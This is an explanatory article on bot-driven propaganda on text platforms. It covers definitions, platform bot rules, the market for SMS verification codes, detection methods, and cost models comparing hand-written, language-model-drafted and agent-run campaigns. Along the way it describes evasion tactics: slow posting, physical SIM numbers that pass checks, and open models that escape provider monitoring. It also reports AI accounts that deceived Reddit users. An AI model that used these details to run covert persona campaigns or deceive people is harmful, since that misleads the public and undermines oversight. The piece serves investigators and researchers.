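# Bot-driven propaganda on text-based social platforms: costs, methods of manipulation and detection

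## What bot-driven propaganda is

Bot-driven propaganda is persuasion that an organised group spreads through fake social media accounts, with software doing some or all of the posting. Governments, political groups and companies all use it. On text-based platforms such as X, Reddit and Telegram, and in Facebook comment threads, it consists of written posts and comments that seem to come from ordinary people. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a joint report with OpenAI and Georgetown University, defines propaganda as information "designed to shape perceptions to further an actor's interest". Under this definition, propaganda doesn't have to be false. These campaigns mostly deceive readers about who is speaking, and plenty of the material they spread is opinion or accurate news.

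### The terms, and an invented example

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what an audience believes or does while hiding who is behind it. *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017), written by Facebook's security staff, limited the term to efforts by governments and organised groups to distort political sentiment. It also distinguished these operations from false news, which people may publish simply to earn money from clicks.

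Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a term from Facebook's rules, means groups of accounts working together to deceive people with false identities. A bot is an account whose posting is wholly or mostly controlled by software. A sockpuppet is a false identity operated by a person, software or both. For its inquiry into Russian interference, the US Senate Intelligence Committee used "troll" to mean a real person who is paid to post inflammatory or misleading messages. A troll farm is an organisation that employs many such people.

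Some sources use these terms differently. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) recommended "social bot" for automated accounts and "sockpuppet" for manually run ones, partly because journalists were using "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably. That distinction is hard to apply now that a person can run an account while software writes all its posts.

Suppose a developer wants a town council to approve a stadium and hires a consultancy to make the plan look popular. Four employees write posts as "Marta, retired nurse" and eleven other invented residents. These twelve accounts are sockpuppets but not bots, because people run them, and the office is a small troll farm. Software runs another sixty accounts, also under invented names, that repost each of Marta's posts within a minute. These accounts are both bots and sockpuppets. All seventy-two accounts are engaged in coordinated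 inauthentic behaviour. They are meant to create a fabricated consensus, which is the false impression that most people in town want the stadium. The consultancy also pays a newspaper columnist, who does not disclose the fee. The column is part of the influence operation even though it involves no fake account.

The town's bus company runs an honest bot that posts delays automatically. An investigator who looked only for automation would flag it and miss Marta. Looking only for coordination might well lead the investigator to start with the three hundred residents who oppose the stadium and have agreed in a group chat to post the same slogan, under their own names, at eight on Thursday evening.

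### What a campaign needs, and the evidence it leaves

Every campaign needs accounts, messages, a means of distribution and a way to hide the operator. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes cases that show traces of each.

Operators create accounts, hijack them or buy them, often cheaply. This leaves traces in creation dates, profile details and odd gaps in activity. One Russian network aimed at Hungary's 2026 election revived dormant Pages (Facebook's public profiles for organisations), some of which it had set up months before and filled with legitimate news. It renamed them simultaneously just before the campaign started, which is much stronger evidence of coordination than a single renamed Page would be.

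The wording of messages can also be a sign of coordination. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour Detection Tree* (Romero Vicente, 2025), a guide from the research organisation EU DisinfoLab, lists identical or similar text across accounts, even in different languages, as well as clumsy translation and spelling mistakes. The last two are probably less useful signs than they were. A network from Ukraine and Bulgaria described in Meta's report used AI to write unique articles for its fake news sites and mixed propaganda in among them.

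Distributing propaganda through bots leaves traces in who comments on whom and how fast. An Israeli for-hire operation kept clusters of automated accounts to comment on its main accounts' posts, an arrangement its staff called "Mother-Child". In the Ukrainian and Bulgarian network, one cluster posted identical narratives from different accounts in very quick succession, which Meta took as a sign of scripting.

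Operators who hide their identity still leave technical records, such as internet addresses, devices, phone numbers and payments. The platform holds most of these records and outsiders see almost none, which is a large part of why independent researchers struggle to name an operator. A small slip can help expose a network. *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018) describes a Page called "Resisters" on which an account of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had been an administrator for seven minutes. This was one of two links that led Facebook to the rest of the network.

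### From paid commenters to language models

Early campaigns relied on human labour. According to documents that hackers leaked in 2012, cited by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Kremlin-backed youth group Nashi was paying people to praise Vladimir Putin in comments and to "dislike" hostile YouTube videos. The Internet Research Agency, which registered as a company in July 2013, organised this work in an office. The fullest account of the agency comes from the allegations in a 2018 US Department of Justice indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. Prosecutors described hundreds of employees in St Petersburg, with departments for graphics, data analysis and search-engine optimisation. By July 2016, more than eighty of them were targeting Americans, in day and night shifts that matched US time zones, and managers circulated lists of US holidays. The agency's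 monthly budget passed $1.25 million that September, but this also covered work aimed at Russians and other foreign audiences.

The agency's output on Facebook looked modest by comparison. Sandberg (2018), then Facebook's chief operating officer, told the Senate that the agency had used some 470 fake Pages and accounts, spent about $100,000 on advertising and posted more than 80,000 pieces of content. The company estimated that the agency's accounts reached as many as 126 million people, a figure that Lawfare's *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations* repeats. The estimate covers possible exposure and does not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

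Bots also posted about the 2016 election, including over 50,000 that Twitter linked to Russia. Automation was fairly primitive then, and much of it only copied and reposted what people had written. Platforms could spot it more easily than they can today. On Facebook, Weedon and colleagues found that coordinated people, not software, did most of the false amplification, because the work required language skills and basic knowledge of the target country's politics.

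Facebook responded with a rule that ignores content. In April 2018 it removed 70 Facebook accounts, 65 Instagram accounts and 138 Pages solely because the Internet Research Agency controlled them, as Stamos explained in *Authenticity Matters*. Some of the posts promoted Russian culture and tourism. That October, *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran* (Gleicher, 2018) defined coordinated inauthentic behavior as people or organisations setting up linked accounts to deceive others about their identity or activities. Facebook can apply such a rule without deciding what is true, but the rule does not cover a lie that a real person posts under a real name.

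Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as particularly sophisticated deception that depends on false identities and whose operators actively try to escape detection or pass as genuine. An older version also required that operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has dropped that condition, so on the wording alone a purely commercial network could qualify.

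Other organisations define coordinated inauthentic behaviour differently. ISD, a research group on extremism and disinformation, requires only that accounts operate together towards a shared goal in its *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour*. Read literally, that definition would include the three hundred stadium opponents. Romero Vicente (2024), in *Revisit the Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour detection tree*, includes authentic accounts where someone has falsified the spread of content, and notes that EU law has no specific definition. It is worth checking which definition a report uses when it identifies coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

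By August 2026, Meta had traced the networks it removed to 81 countries and found that they targeted at least 135. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France. The leading countries of origin are the same as in Meta's 2024 review, whose figures Social Media Today reported.

| Country of origin | Networks removed, 2024 review | Networks removed, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
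| Russia | 39 | 53 |
| Iran | 31 | 41 |
| China | 11 | 14 |

These are cumulative totals of the networks that one company has found and chosen to disclose since 2017. Each network counts once regardless of size, so the Israeli operation, with 1,259 accounts and 4 Pages, counts the same as the Hungarian election network, with 6 accounts and 4 Pages. A network can also originate in a country without that country's government sponsoring it.

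The biggest change since 2018 is the use of language models to write posts. A language model is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Copy-and-paste bots were easy to spot because anyone can search for identical text. Searching is much less effective against a language model, which can write the same complaint in a hundred different voices from one instruction.

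A token is the unit of text these models process, and is about three quarters of an English word. Companies charge for their models by the token, and a sixty-word post is roughly eighty tokens.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer cannot monitor or stop its use. Investigators therefore lose a source of leads, because a company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse and warn others. Meta, for example, found a Russian network behind a fictitious think tank, the "International Burke Institute", after OpenAI shared information about it.

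An AI agent is a language model that can use software to carry out tasks, such as opening accounts and posting. A simple bot follows a fixed script, while an agent can plan several steps and adjust when one fails.

Meta identified some use of generative AI in every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour in its August 2026 report, though in some cases this was little more than a profile photo. The use of agents is newer. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warned of swarms, which are groups of cooperating agents that imitate human social behaviour. Some operators in 2026 have used agents to run part of a campaign, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. It distinguishes such swarms from AI-assisted writing and from centrally managed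 sets of invented personas, and much of what people call a swarm is probably one of those two.

### The investigator's questions

Anyone who suspects a campaign has five questions to answer, ideally in this order: is it automated, is it coordinated, who runs it, did it reach anyone, and what should the platform or the target do about it?

To judge whether accounts or posts are automated, investigators often use a detector, a program that scores them. How far its results can be trusted depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of all the accounts or posts examined that are fake. Recall is the share of the fake ones that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake. In a set of 10,000 accounts of which 200 are fake, the base rate is 2%. A detector that catches 180 of the fakes has a recall of 90%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 genuine accounts,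 or 490, its precision is only 27%, so nearly three in four flagged accounts are genuine. If half the accounts in the set were fake, the same detector's precision would be about 95%. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tested accounts were fake.

Investigators need to test for coordination separately from automation, because people can coordinate by hand and bots can work alone. They often draw a coordination network, a graph linking accounts that behave more alike than independent users should. They then have to check whether the linked accounts are who they say they are, because genuine campaigners, such as opponents of a stadium, can also behave alike. Romero Vicente combines 50 indicators of coordination, authenticity, source and impact into a likelihood score from 0 to 100%, and stresses that no single feature proves a case. The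 "Save the Children" campaign by followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, scored medium-low on this method.

Identifying who runs a network means identifying the people at the keyboard and then whoever pays them. The owner of an internet address is weak evidence for either, since operators work through commercial servers or hacked computers. In July 2018 Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts, including "Resisters", without naming who was behind them. Some of the methods matched those of the Internet Research Agency, but the agency's methods were public by then and another group could have copied them. Facebook did not need to know who ran a network to enforce its rules, according to the post by Gleicher and colleagues.

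Reach varies widely, even within one network. More than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages in that July takedown, but four of the eight Pages had ten followers or fewer and the Instagram accounts had none. The people behind the "International Burke Institute" spent about $6,400 on advertising, and about 200 accounts followed their Pages. Investigators often rate reach with the Breakout Scale, which sorts operations into six categories by how far their content spread beyond their own accounts.

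Deciding how to respond is hardest when real people have joined in. The "Resisters" Page created an event for a protest in Washington and recruited the administrators of five legitimate Pages as co-hosts. The administrators posted transport details in good faith, and more than 600 users said they would attend. Facebook disabled the event, contacted the five administrators and began telling the users what had happened. Meta's current policy is to remove the fake accounts and Pages, but it may leave up the genuine groups that operators targeted or co-opted.

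## Why text platforms are easy to automate

Software can imitate a commenter far more convincingly than a video presenter, and with far less effort. This is mostly because of the format of written posts, but also because platforms require little of new accounts.

### Properties of written posts

Posts are short, and nobody has to film or edit anything. A thousand posts of sixty words come to about 80,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, and a language model can write that much for very little money. Text-only posts also don't look unusual. On Bluesky, a network similar to X that runs on an open protocol, users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, and only about one in six contained a photo, video or other media (Bluesky, 2026).

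Software can also read the conversation it is joining, because a thread is already in the form a language model needs. If someone complains about parking at the new stadium, a bot can reply about parking, which the copy-and-repost bots of 2016 could not do. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. In a 2025 experiment on Reddit, AI accounts argued with users about controversial subjects, and Social Media Today reported that the users had no indication they were talking to bots.

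A text account doesn't have to keep a face or voice consistent from one post to the next. A persona such as "Marta, retired nurse" needs only a name, a picture and a few facts, and it can claim any experience that suits the argument. The software developer Willison (2025) doubted that the Reddit experiment compared machines with people fairly, because its accounts could invent personal stories. The results may show only that debaters who can make up a life story do better than those who stick to their own. Pictures can still reveal that an account is fake. In May 2026 a Bluesky user documented a cluster of unlabelled AI accounts that chatted to each other about hiking, co-parenting and nursing shifts. The blogger astral100, who retold the case, noted misshapen utensils in their images and a nurse's uniform sitting upright on its own.

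Replies on text platforms don't have to be immediate. A five-second pause is awkward on a live video call, but a comment that arrives after forty minutes is ordinary. In that time, software can discard a bad draft or an employee can check it, and one employee can manage many accounts in turn. TechSpot reported that unusually rapid posting is one of the signs that prompt Reddit to check an account, and an operator who posts slowly avoids it.

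Pseudonyms are normal on most text platforms. X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy does not require users to display their real identity, and it lets one person run up to ten accounts for different purposes. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said its checks aim to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Bluesky had verified 4,327 accounts by the end of 2025, about one in ten thousand users. An investigator can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing verification badge or an obviously invented name.

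Mistakes are hard to notice in short posts. Twenty words leave little room for a contradiction, and readers attribute odd phrasing to haste or a phone keyboard. Contradictions become easier to find as an account posts more. A persona may be a widow in March and mention her husband in June, and anyone who reads the account's whole history can compare the two posts. It's usually better to judge an account by its history than by any single comment.

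### Access, identity checks and bot rules in late 2026

Most platforms offer an API, an official way for outside software to read and post. Platforms differ a good deal in their terms and in what they require of new users. The entries for Telegram and Facebook describe long-standing arrangements.

| Platform | Access for automated posting | Identity checks | Rules on declared bots |
|---|---|---|---|
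| X | Paid API; scripting the website is banned | No real name; limits on accounts per phone number; human check if an account looks suspicious | "Automated" label, named operator, link to an account that a person manages |
| Reddit | Permitted for compliant accounts, which developers can register | No real name; human check in rare cases | "App" label |
| Telegram | Official API for bots | Phone number | The app marks bot accounts as bots |
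| Bluesky | Open API at little or no cost | No real name; age check where local law requires one | "Bot" label that the account applies to itself |
| Facebook comments | API for Pages, not for personal profiles | Everyday name expected | Rules concern false identity more than automation |

X has made the most visible changes to its terms. In February 2026 it blocked automated replies through its API unless the original author has mentioned or quoted the replying account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). X's *Automation rules* also forbid automated likes and require written approval for any AI reply bot. In April the company replaced its flat-rate API plans with charges of $0.015 for a post and $0.20 for a post with a link (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Three hundred posts without links now cost $4.50, while the cheapest flat-rate plan had cost $200.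 The surcharge on links probably hurts scammers, who need a click, more than propagandists, whose message is often the post itself.

A covert operator has little reason to use this channel, because X requires every automated account on it to carry a label and say who runs it. The alternative is to automate the website directly, which X threatens to punish with permanent suspension. Many operators evidently take the risk. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a crackdown on automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

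X added another obstacle in October. When it suspects that an account is a bot, it asks the user for a selfie video or for Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Passing proves that a person was present for the check, but that person may still leave all the writing to software.

Reddit took a similar approach in March 2026. Developers can register permitted bots, which have carried an "App" label on their profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Accounts that seem "fishy" may have to prove that a human is behind them by using a passkey (a login stored on the user's own device) or Face ID. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes Huffman as calling such cases "rare". Reddit also removes about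 100,000 bot accounts a day, MediaPost reported, though that figure doesn't show how many it misses.

Bluesky is the most open of the five. It welcomes bots that post on a schedule and asks them to interact only with users who have tagged them. It bans bulk interactions and tools that generate accounts, but its "bot" label is voluntary. The AT Protocol's *Build an Agent* guide shows developers how to apply the label to their own accounts. About 59% of the AI agents that the blogger astral100 tracks use it. One blogger's list is weak evidence, and the true rate is probably lower because agents that hide well don't get listed. Bluesky suspended almost 3,600 accounts for influence operations in 2025, most of them linked to state-aligned foreign actors, chiefly Russian, according to heise's *Bluesky*.

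Telegram requires a phone number but lets users go by any name, while Facebook expects people to use the name they go by in everyday life. An account for an invented resident therefore breaks Facebook's rules from the first day, but a plausible name is easy to make up, and the rule only helps if someone checks whether the person is real.

Labels of this kind identify only bots whose operators disclose them, as the bus company will with its delay bot. The sixty accounts that repost Marta won't carry a label, so a missing label doesn't show that a person runs the account. The rules are still useful to someone reporting a campaign to X, because an unlabelled automated account breaks them regardless of what it posts.

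### The price of an account

None of the five platforms routinely verifies new users' identities, so the main barrier at sign-up is often a phone number. Most platforms send a code to that number by SMS before they open an account, which is supposed to confirm that a human is signing up. Vendors now sell these codes, using "farms" of thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers to receive them. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a vendor can recover the card's cost on the popular ones and profit from the rest.

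Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, measured this market with the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily prices in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. They identified seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. According to the index's *Methodology*, a vendor had to make its prices and stock freely available and sell codes similar in quality to the others' to be included. The index uses four vendors at a time and keeps others in reserve. A script records the price and number of codes on offer for each platform in each country.

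The index weights its averages by stock. If one vendor lists 900 codes at $0.10 and another lists 100 at $1.00, the weighted average is $0.19, compared with a simple average of $0.55. This is a sensible estimate of what a bulk buyer would pay, but it uses asking prices, and a large stock of poor-quality phone numbers would lower it.

In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules, which other governments could copy. High prices protect a country's readers only if bot operators need a local number, and many platforms don't require one. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, pointed out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without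 most users noticing.

A verification cost a worldwide average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. At these prices, accounts are close to disposable. Verifying replacements for the 42,000 chatbot accounts that X removed in July 2026 would cost about $4,200. The next month X reported a farm of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which were posting content against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Verifying the whole farm at the index price would have cost about $20,000, though its operator may have paid less, or nothing, if it owned the SIM cards. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, said that state actors often rely on their own closed infrastructure, so the index captures their activity only when they outsource it.

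The listed price doesn't account for failed verifications. In tests with US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of this difference is due to the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as a business service, and many platforms now block them. A number from an ordinary carrier's physical SIM card looks much like any other customer's.

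The cost of a working account is the price of a code divided by the success rate, assuming the buyer pays for failed attempts. At the US average of $0.26 per code, a working account costs $1.24 if 21% of attempts succeed and $0.29 if 90% do. The more reliable provider could therefore charge about four times as much per code and still cost less per working account.

Failed registrations also add to an operator's costs because some platforms ban the internet address used. An operator who wants 1,000 working accounts would expect about 3,760 failures with the weaker provider and about 110 with the stronger one. Blocking cheap numbers therefore raises the operator's costs even when the advertised price stays the same. It also gives the platform a record of thousands of failed sign-ups to examine.

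A newly verified account has no history or followers, and the platform may remove it within days. The price of a verification code is therefore only the minimum cost of a new account, and a full campaign costs far more. Operators who hijack accounts or revive dormant ones don't need to buy codes, and others buy fake engagement directly. A 2022 study that Dek co-wrote found that €10 bought about 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, so a comment cost 5 cents, fifty times as much as a like.

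Account prices on Telegram and WhatsApp also rise before elections. The Cambridge team examined eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The price of an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The team attributes the difference to phone numbers, which Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display. The number reveals the account's country of origin, so an operator has to buy locally, which raises local demand. Facebook and Instagram accounts can come from anywhere, and worldwide demand for them is high all year.

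That explanation fits the pattern well, but the data don't show who bought the accounts. Scammers may also be busier around elections, and a fall in supply would also raise prices. The increases are small in cash terms, about 11 cents for a Telegram account, and would hardly deter anyone. A jump in local prices gives investigators a reason to start watching a country's Telegram channels before a vote, but it can't show whether a particular channel is fake.

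### Limits of the comparison with video

Video sites have text too. A bot that comments under a YouTube video benefits from every property of text described above, and its account isn't necessarily more expensive. A verification for TikTok costs $0.11 on average, a cent more than one for X. Ease of automation therefore depends more on the format than on the site, and the difference only appears when the account has to produce a video.

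Text is also the easiest medium to search. An investigator with an ordinary computer can search millions of posts for a phrase, a link or a claimed occupation, whereas speech in a video must be transcribed first. Language models have made identical wording rarer, but investigators can still check what an account said about itself in earlier posts, when it posted and whom it replied to.

Platforms are making those traces harder for outsiders to collect, partly to keep out bots and scrapers. X bans scraping and charges $0.005 for each post read through its API, so a sample of 100,000 posts costs $500. In October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience" (McKay, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*). He said that the "vast majority" of unauthorised scraping happens through logged-out browsing. Some journalists and researchers also read threads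 without logging in. Reddit plans to begin testing the restriction outside the United States in the coming months.

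## What a text campaign costs compared with video

Generating a short post costs thousands of times less than generating a ten-second video clip. The difference in cost between whole text and video campaigns is much smaller, because most of the money in a text campaign can go on people's time. An investigator who can estimate that time can also estimate how many staff a campaign needed, or judge whether anyone read its posts before they were published.

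### The cost of a usable post

A post written by a person costs *w*/*h*, the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts they write in an hour. If the stadium consultancy pays an employee $20 an hour to write 20 posts an hour as Marta, each post costs $1.

If a language model writes the drafts, the employee only has to read them and throw out the bad ones. A draft then costs *c* to generate and *w*/*r* to check, where *r* is the number of drafts the employee reviews in an hour. Only a share *p* of the drafts are good enough to post, and those have to cover the cost of the rest:

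cost per usable post = (*c* + *w*/*r*) / *p*

If a reviewer checks 80 drafts an hour, each check costs 25 cents, and the cost of generating the drafts is negligible. A usable post then costs about 33 cents if three-quarters of the drafts are usable, and $2.50 if only a tenth are. In the second case, the consultancy would save money by going back to writing posts by hand.

The two methods cost the same when (*c* + *w*/*r*)/*p* equals *w*/*h*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even share:

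break-even *p* = *h*/*r* + *c*/(*w*/*h*)

The second term is the price of a draft divided by the price of a hand-written post. If a hand-written post costs $1 and a draft costs a hundredth of a cent, this term is 0.01%, so the break-even is very nearly *h*/*r*. Someone who can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one post breaks even if 25% of the drafts are usable.

The break-even point does not depend on wages. A troll farm that pays $2 an hour breaks even at the same point as a consultancy that pays $50, although it saves far less per post. The other two quantities, *p* and *r*, depend on each other. An employee who rewrites weak drafts will use more of them but get through fewer per hour, so an estimate of *p* is of little use without the corresponding *r*.

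### Estimates from 2023

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put figures on essentially the same model, taking wages and output rates from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. Output ranged from about 5 posts an hour for Internet Research Agency staff who ran Twitter accounts to 25 an hour at Cyber Front Z, a later outfit that expected 200 comments a shift. Across 10,000 random combinations drawn from these ranges, a hand-written post cost between $0.06 and $1.91, and $0.44 on average.

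The weakest input is the speed of review. Nobody had timed propagandists checking machine drafts, so Musser relied on studies of programmers who use AI to complete code, and assumed that checking is two to ten times as fast as writing. Nearly all the uncertainty in the break-even point comes from this assumption. A one-line comment may well be quicker to judge than a piece of code.

On average, a model became worth using once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. This matches the four-drafts example above partly by coincidence. With Musser's ranges, checking time accounts for about 20 of the 25 percentage points, and 2023 model prices account for most of the rest. Those prices have since fallen so far that the same assumptions would now give a threshold of about 20%.

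Big operators would save a lot of money. If 75% of a model's drafts were usable, a campaign of 10 million tweets would save about $3 million (with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million), or more than two-thirds of the cost of writing them. That volume is realistic for a state. Musser estimated from the file sizes of Twitter's public takedown data that networks linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted at least 15 million tweets by the end of 2021. Some of those networks would have saved much less because they were already heavily automated. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts, for example, were quotations from the Quran.

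Musser also asked whether AI companies could make misuse expensive by monitoring their customers. In Musser's cost model, each time a company catches an operator and closes the account, setting up again takes the operator half an hour to two hours of staff time, worth $6.84 on average. If the only alternative were writing by hand, an operator using a language model with 75% usable drafts would give it up only once the chance of being caught reached roughly 4% per output.

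Open-weight models limit how much monitoring can raise an operator's costs, because an operator will never spend more on evading a company's monitoring than it would cost to switch to one. If the open model was 90% as reliable as the company's, monitoring could add at most $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-tweet campaign. Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a higher figure, $740,000, when 70% of the open model's drafts are usable and 75% of the hosted model's are. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's average inputs, which put the cost of switching between those two models at about $96,000, so the $250,000 estimate is probably safer to quote. Monitoring is a weak way to raise costs, but it is still worth doing for the leads it gives investigators.

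The same analysis suggests that investigators are unlikely to find a campaign running on a model built from scratch for propaganda. Adapting an existing open model for $600 paid off after about 130,000 posts, while training one from scratch for $4.6 million paid off only after about 410 million, which is more than even most governments post.

Operators don't always choose the cheapest method, possibly because convenience matters more to them than cost. In spring 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, apparently because someone had connected the accounts to it and nobody was reading the results. By Musser's figures, an open model would have been cheaper for all but fairly small campaigns.

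### What agents have changed

Musser assumed that a person chooses which conversations to join, prompts the model and approves each draft. An AI agent can now do all of this. If the operator lets it, the cost of human review, *w*/*r*, disappears and a usable post costs only *c*/*p*. This saves far more than any fall in model prices could. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker paid $5.47 an hour checks 90 drafts an hour, at a cost of 6 cents each, while generating a draft now costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

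Two of Musser's smaller assumptions are also out of date. Musser priced a post at 40 output tokens and ignored the text the model had to read first. An agent that replies to people has to read the thread, and usually a record of what its persona has already said, so most of its tokens are input. Musser also counted the penalty for getting caught as hours of staff time. Software can now do some of that work, so monitoring deters operators even less than the 2023 figures suggest.

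Human checkers may still be common in practice. Schroeder and Badji found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale, and operators have good reasons to keep a person reviewing posts. A single absurd reply can expose an account, which may lead to the rest of the network. Musser noted that full automation was already workable for campaigns that only aim to distract, because the quality of each post hardly matters. Exposure would do much more damage to a campaign built on a few trusted personas.

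Musser did not count the cost of accounts or distribution, but acknowledged that they can cost more than the content. Agents haven't removed those costs, which limit how far an operator can expand even when the text is nearly free.

### 100,000 posts and 100,000 clips

Suppose a campaign needs 100,000 replies, and for each one the model reads 500 tokens of context and writes 50, or about 38 words. The campaign would use 50 million tokens of input and 5 million of output. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI's rate card for business customers listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the input would cost $5 and the output $2.50. The table compares this with the larger models in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, and with 100,000 ten-second clips in 720p with sound, at the rates Google Cloud listed in late November.

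| Model | List price | 100,000 posts or clips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (text) | $0.10 in, $0.50 out per million tokens | $7.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (text) | $2 in, $10 out | $150 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (text) | $8 in, $40 out | $600 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite (video) | $0.05 per second | $50,000 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (video) | about $0.07 per second | about $69,500 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast (video) | $0.10 per second | $100,000 |
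| Veo 3.1 (video) | $0.40 per second | $400,000 |

The cheapest video model in the table costs about 6,700 times as much as the cheapest text model. An operator could spend less on video by accepting worse quality. The same clips cost $30,000 with Veo 3.1 Lite without sound, and about $23,000 with Omni 1.2 Flash at 360p, a resolution that looks poor on anything but a phone. Even the lower figure is more than 3,000 times the price of the posts.

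The campaign's other costs narrow the gap considerably. Suppose the operator runs 1,000 accounts that each post 100 times, and pays the average verification prices given earlier, $0.10 on X and $0.11 on TikTok. Staff check every draft, earning $5.47 an hour and checking 90 drafts an hour, which are Musser's midpoints. If 75% of drafts are usable, the operator has to generate and check about 133,000 to get 100,000 usable ones. Applying the same checking speed and usable share to clips understates the cost of video, because a reviewer has to watch each clip through and generated footage can go wrong in more ways.

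| Item | Text (GPT-6 Luna) | Video (Veo 3.1 Lite) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, including rejected drafts | $10 | $66,700 |
| Human checking | $8,100 | $8,100 |
| 1,000 verified accounts | $100 | $110 |
| Total | $8,210 | $74,910 |
| Total if nobody checks and the operator posts every draft | $108 | $50,110 |

The video campaign costs about nine times as much as the text campaign when both include checking, and more than 460 times as much when neither does. The gap widens because checking makes up almost 99% of the text campaign's cost, while generation makes up 89% of the video campaign's. Without checking, the accounts are the largest item in the text budget.

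Writing the 100,000 posts by hand would cost about $36,500, at the same wage and a rate of 15 posts an hour. Using the model therefore saves the operator nearly four-fifths of that cost, even if someone reads every draft.

These totals are minimums because they leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts, paying managers and hiding the operator's internet connections. A higher wage would raise the totals most. At $20 an hour, the checking alone costs almost $30,000, and the text campaign costs a little under a third as much as the video one.

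An agent may also use far more than 550 tokens per post. If it reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each reply, including its planning, generation costs $250 on GPT-6 Luna and $5,000 on GPT-6.2 Sol. The cost on Sol isn't far below the wages of the people the agents would replace. An operator who wants capable agents may therefore save little money in a country where labour is cheap, though the agents would work faster and there would be fewer employees who could talk to journalists.

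The model is probably most useful to an investigator for estimating, from the number of posts, how much staff time it would take to check them. Checking 133,000 drafts takes about 1,480 hours, or roughly a month's work for nine people. If 100,000 varied and relevant replies appear over one weekend, either the operator has a large staff or nobody read the replies before they were posted. If nobody read them, an investigator can look for mistakes that any reader would have caught, such as stray refusal messages or replies to the wrong person. Volume alone is weak evidence of who is paying, because the total cost is low enough that a local property developer could afford the campaign as easily as a government could.

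### Cost per person persuaded

A cheap post is a poor bargain if nobody reads it. A fairer comparison divides the cost of the campaign, *C*, by the number of people it persuades. That number is roughly the number of views, *V*, multiplied by the effect per view, *e*, which is the chance that one view changes someone's mind:

cost per person persuaded = *C* / (*V* × *e*)

The checked video campaign costs about nine times as much as the text campaign, so to be equally cost-effective it needs nine times the views, nine times the effect per view, or a combination such as three times each. If each post gets 20 views and a view of either format has the same effect, each clip needs about 180 views, or more than 9,000 without checking. In experiments, video has been only slightly more persuasive than text, so clips would have to make up for their higher cost mostly by getting more views.

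*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* applies the same calculation to elections and suggests that reaching an audience costs far more than producing the message.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that conventional political advertising costs about $100 per persuaded voter, assuming a price of $50 per thousand views and one voter persuaded per 2,000 views. It estimates that persuasion by chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per voter. In the $74 case, each conversation costs $3.68. About 5 cents of that pays for the language model, and the rest pays for advertisements to find people willing to talk to a chatbot.

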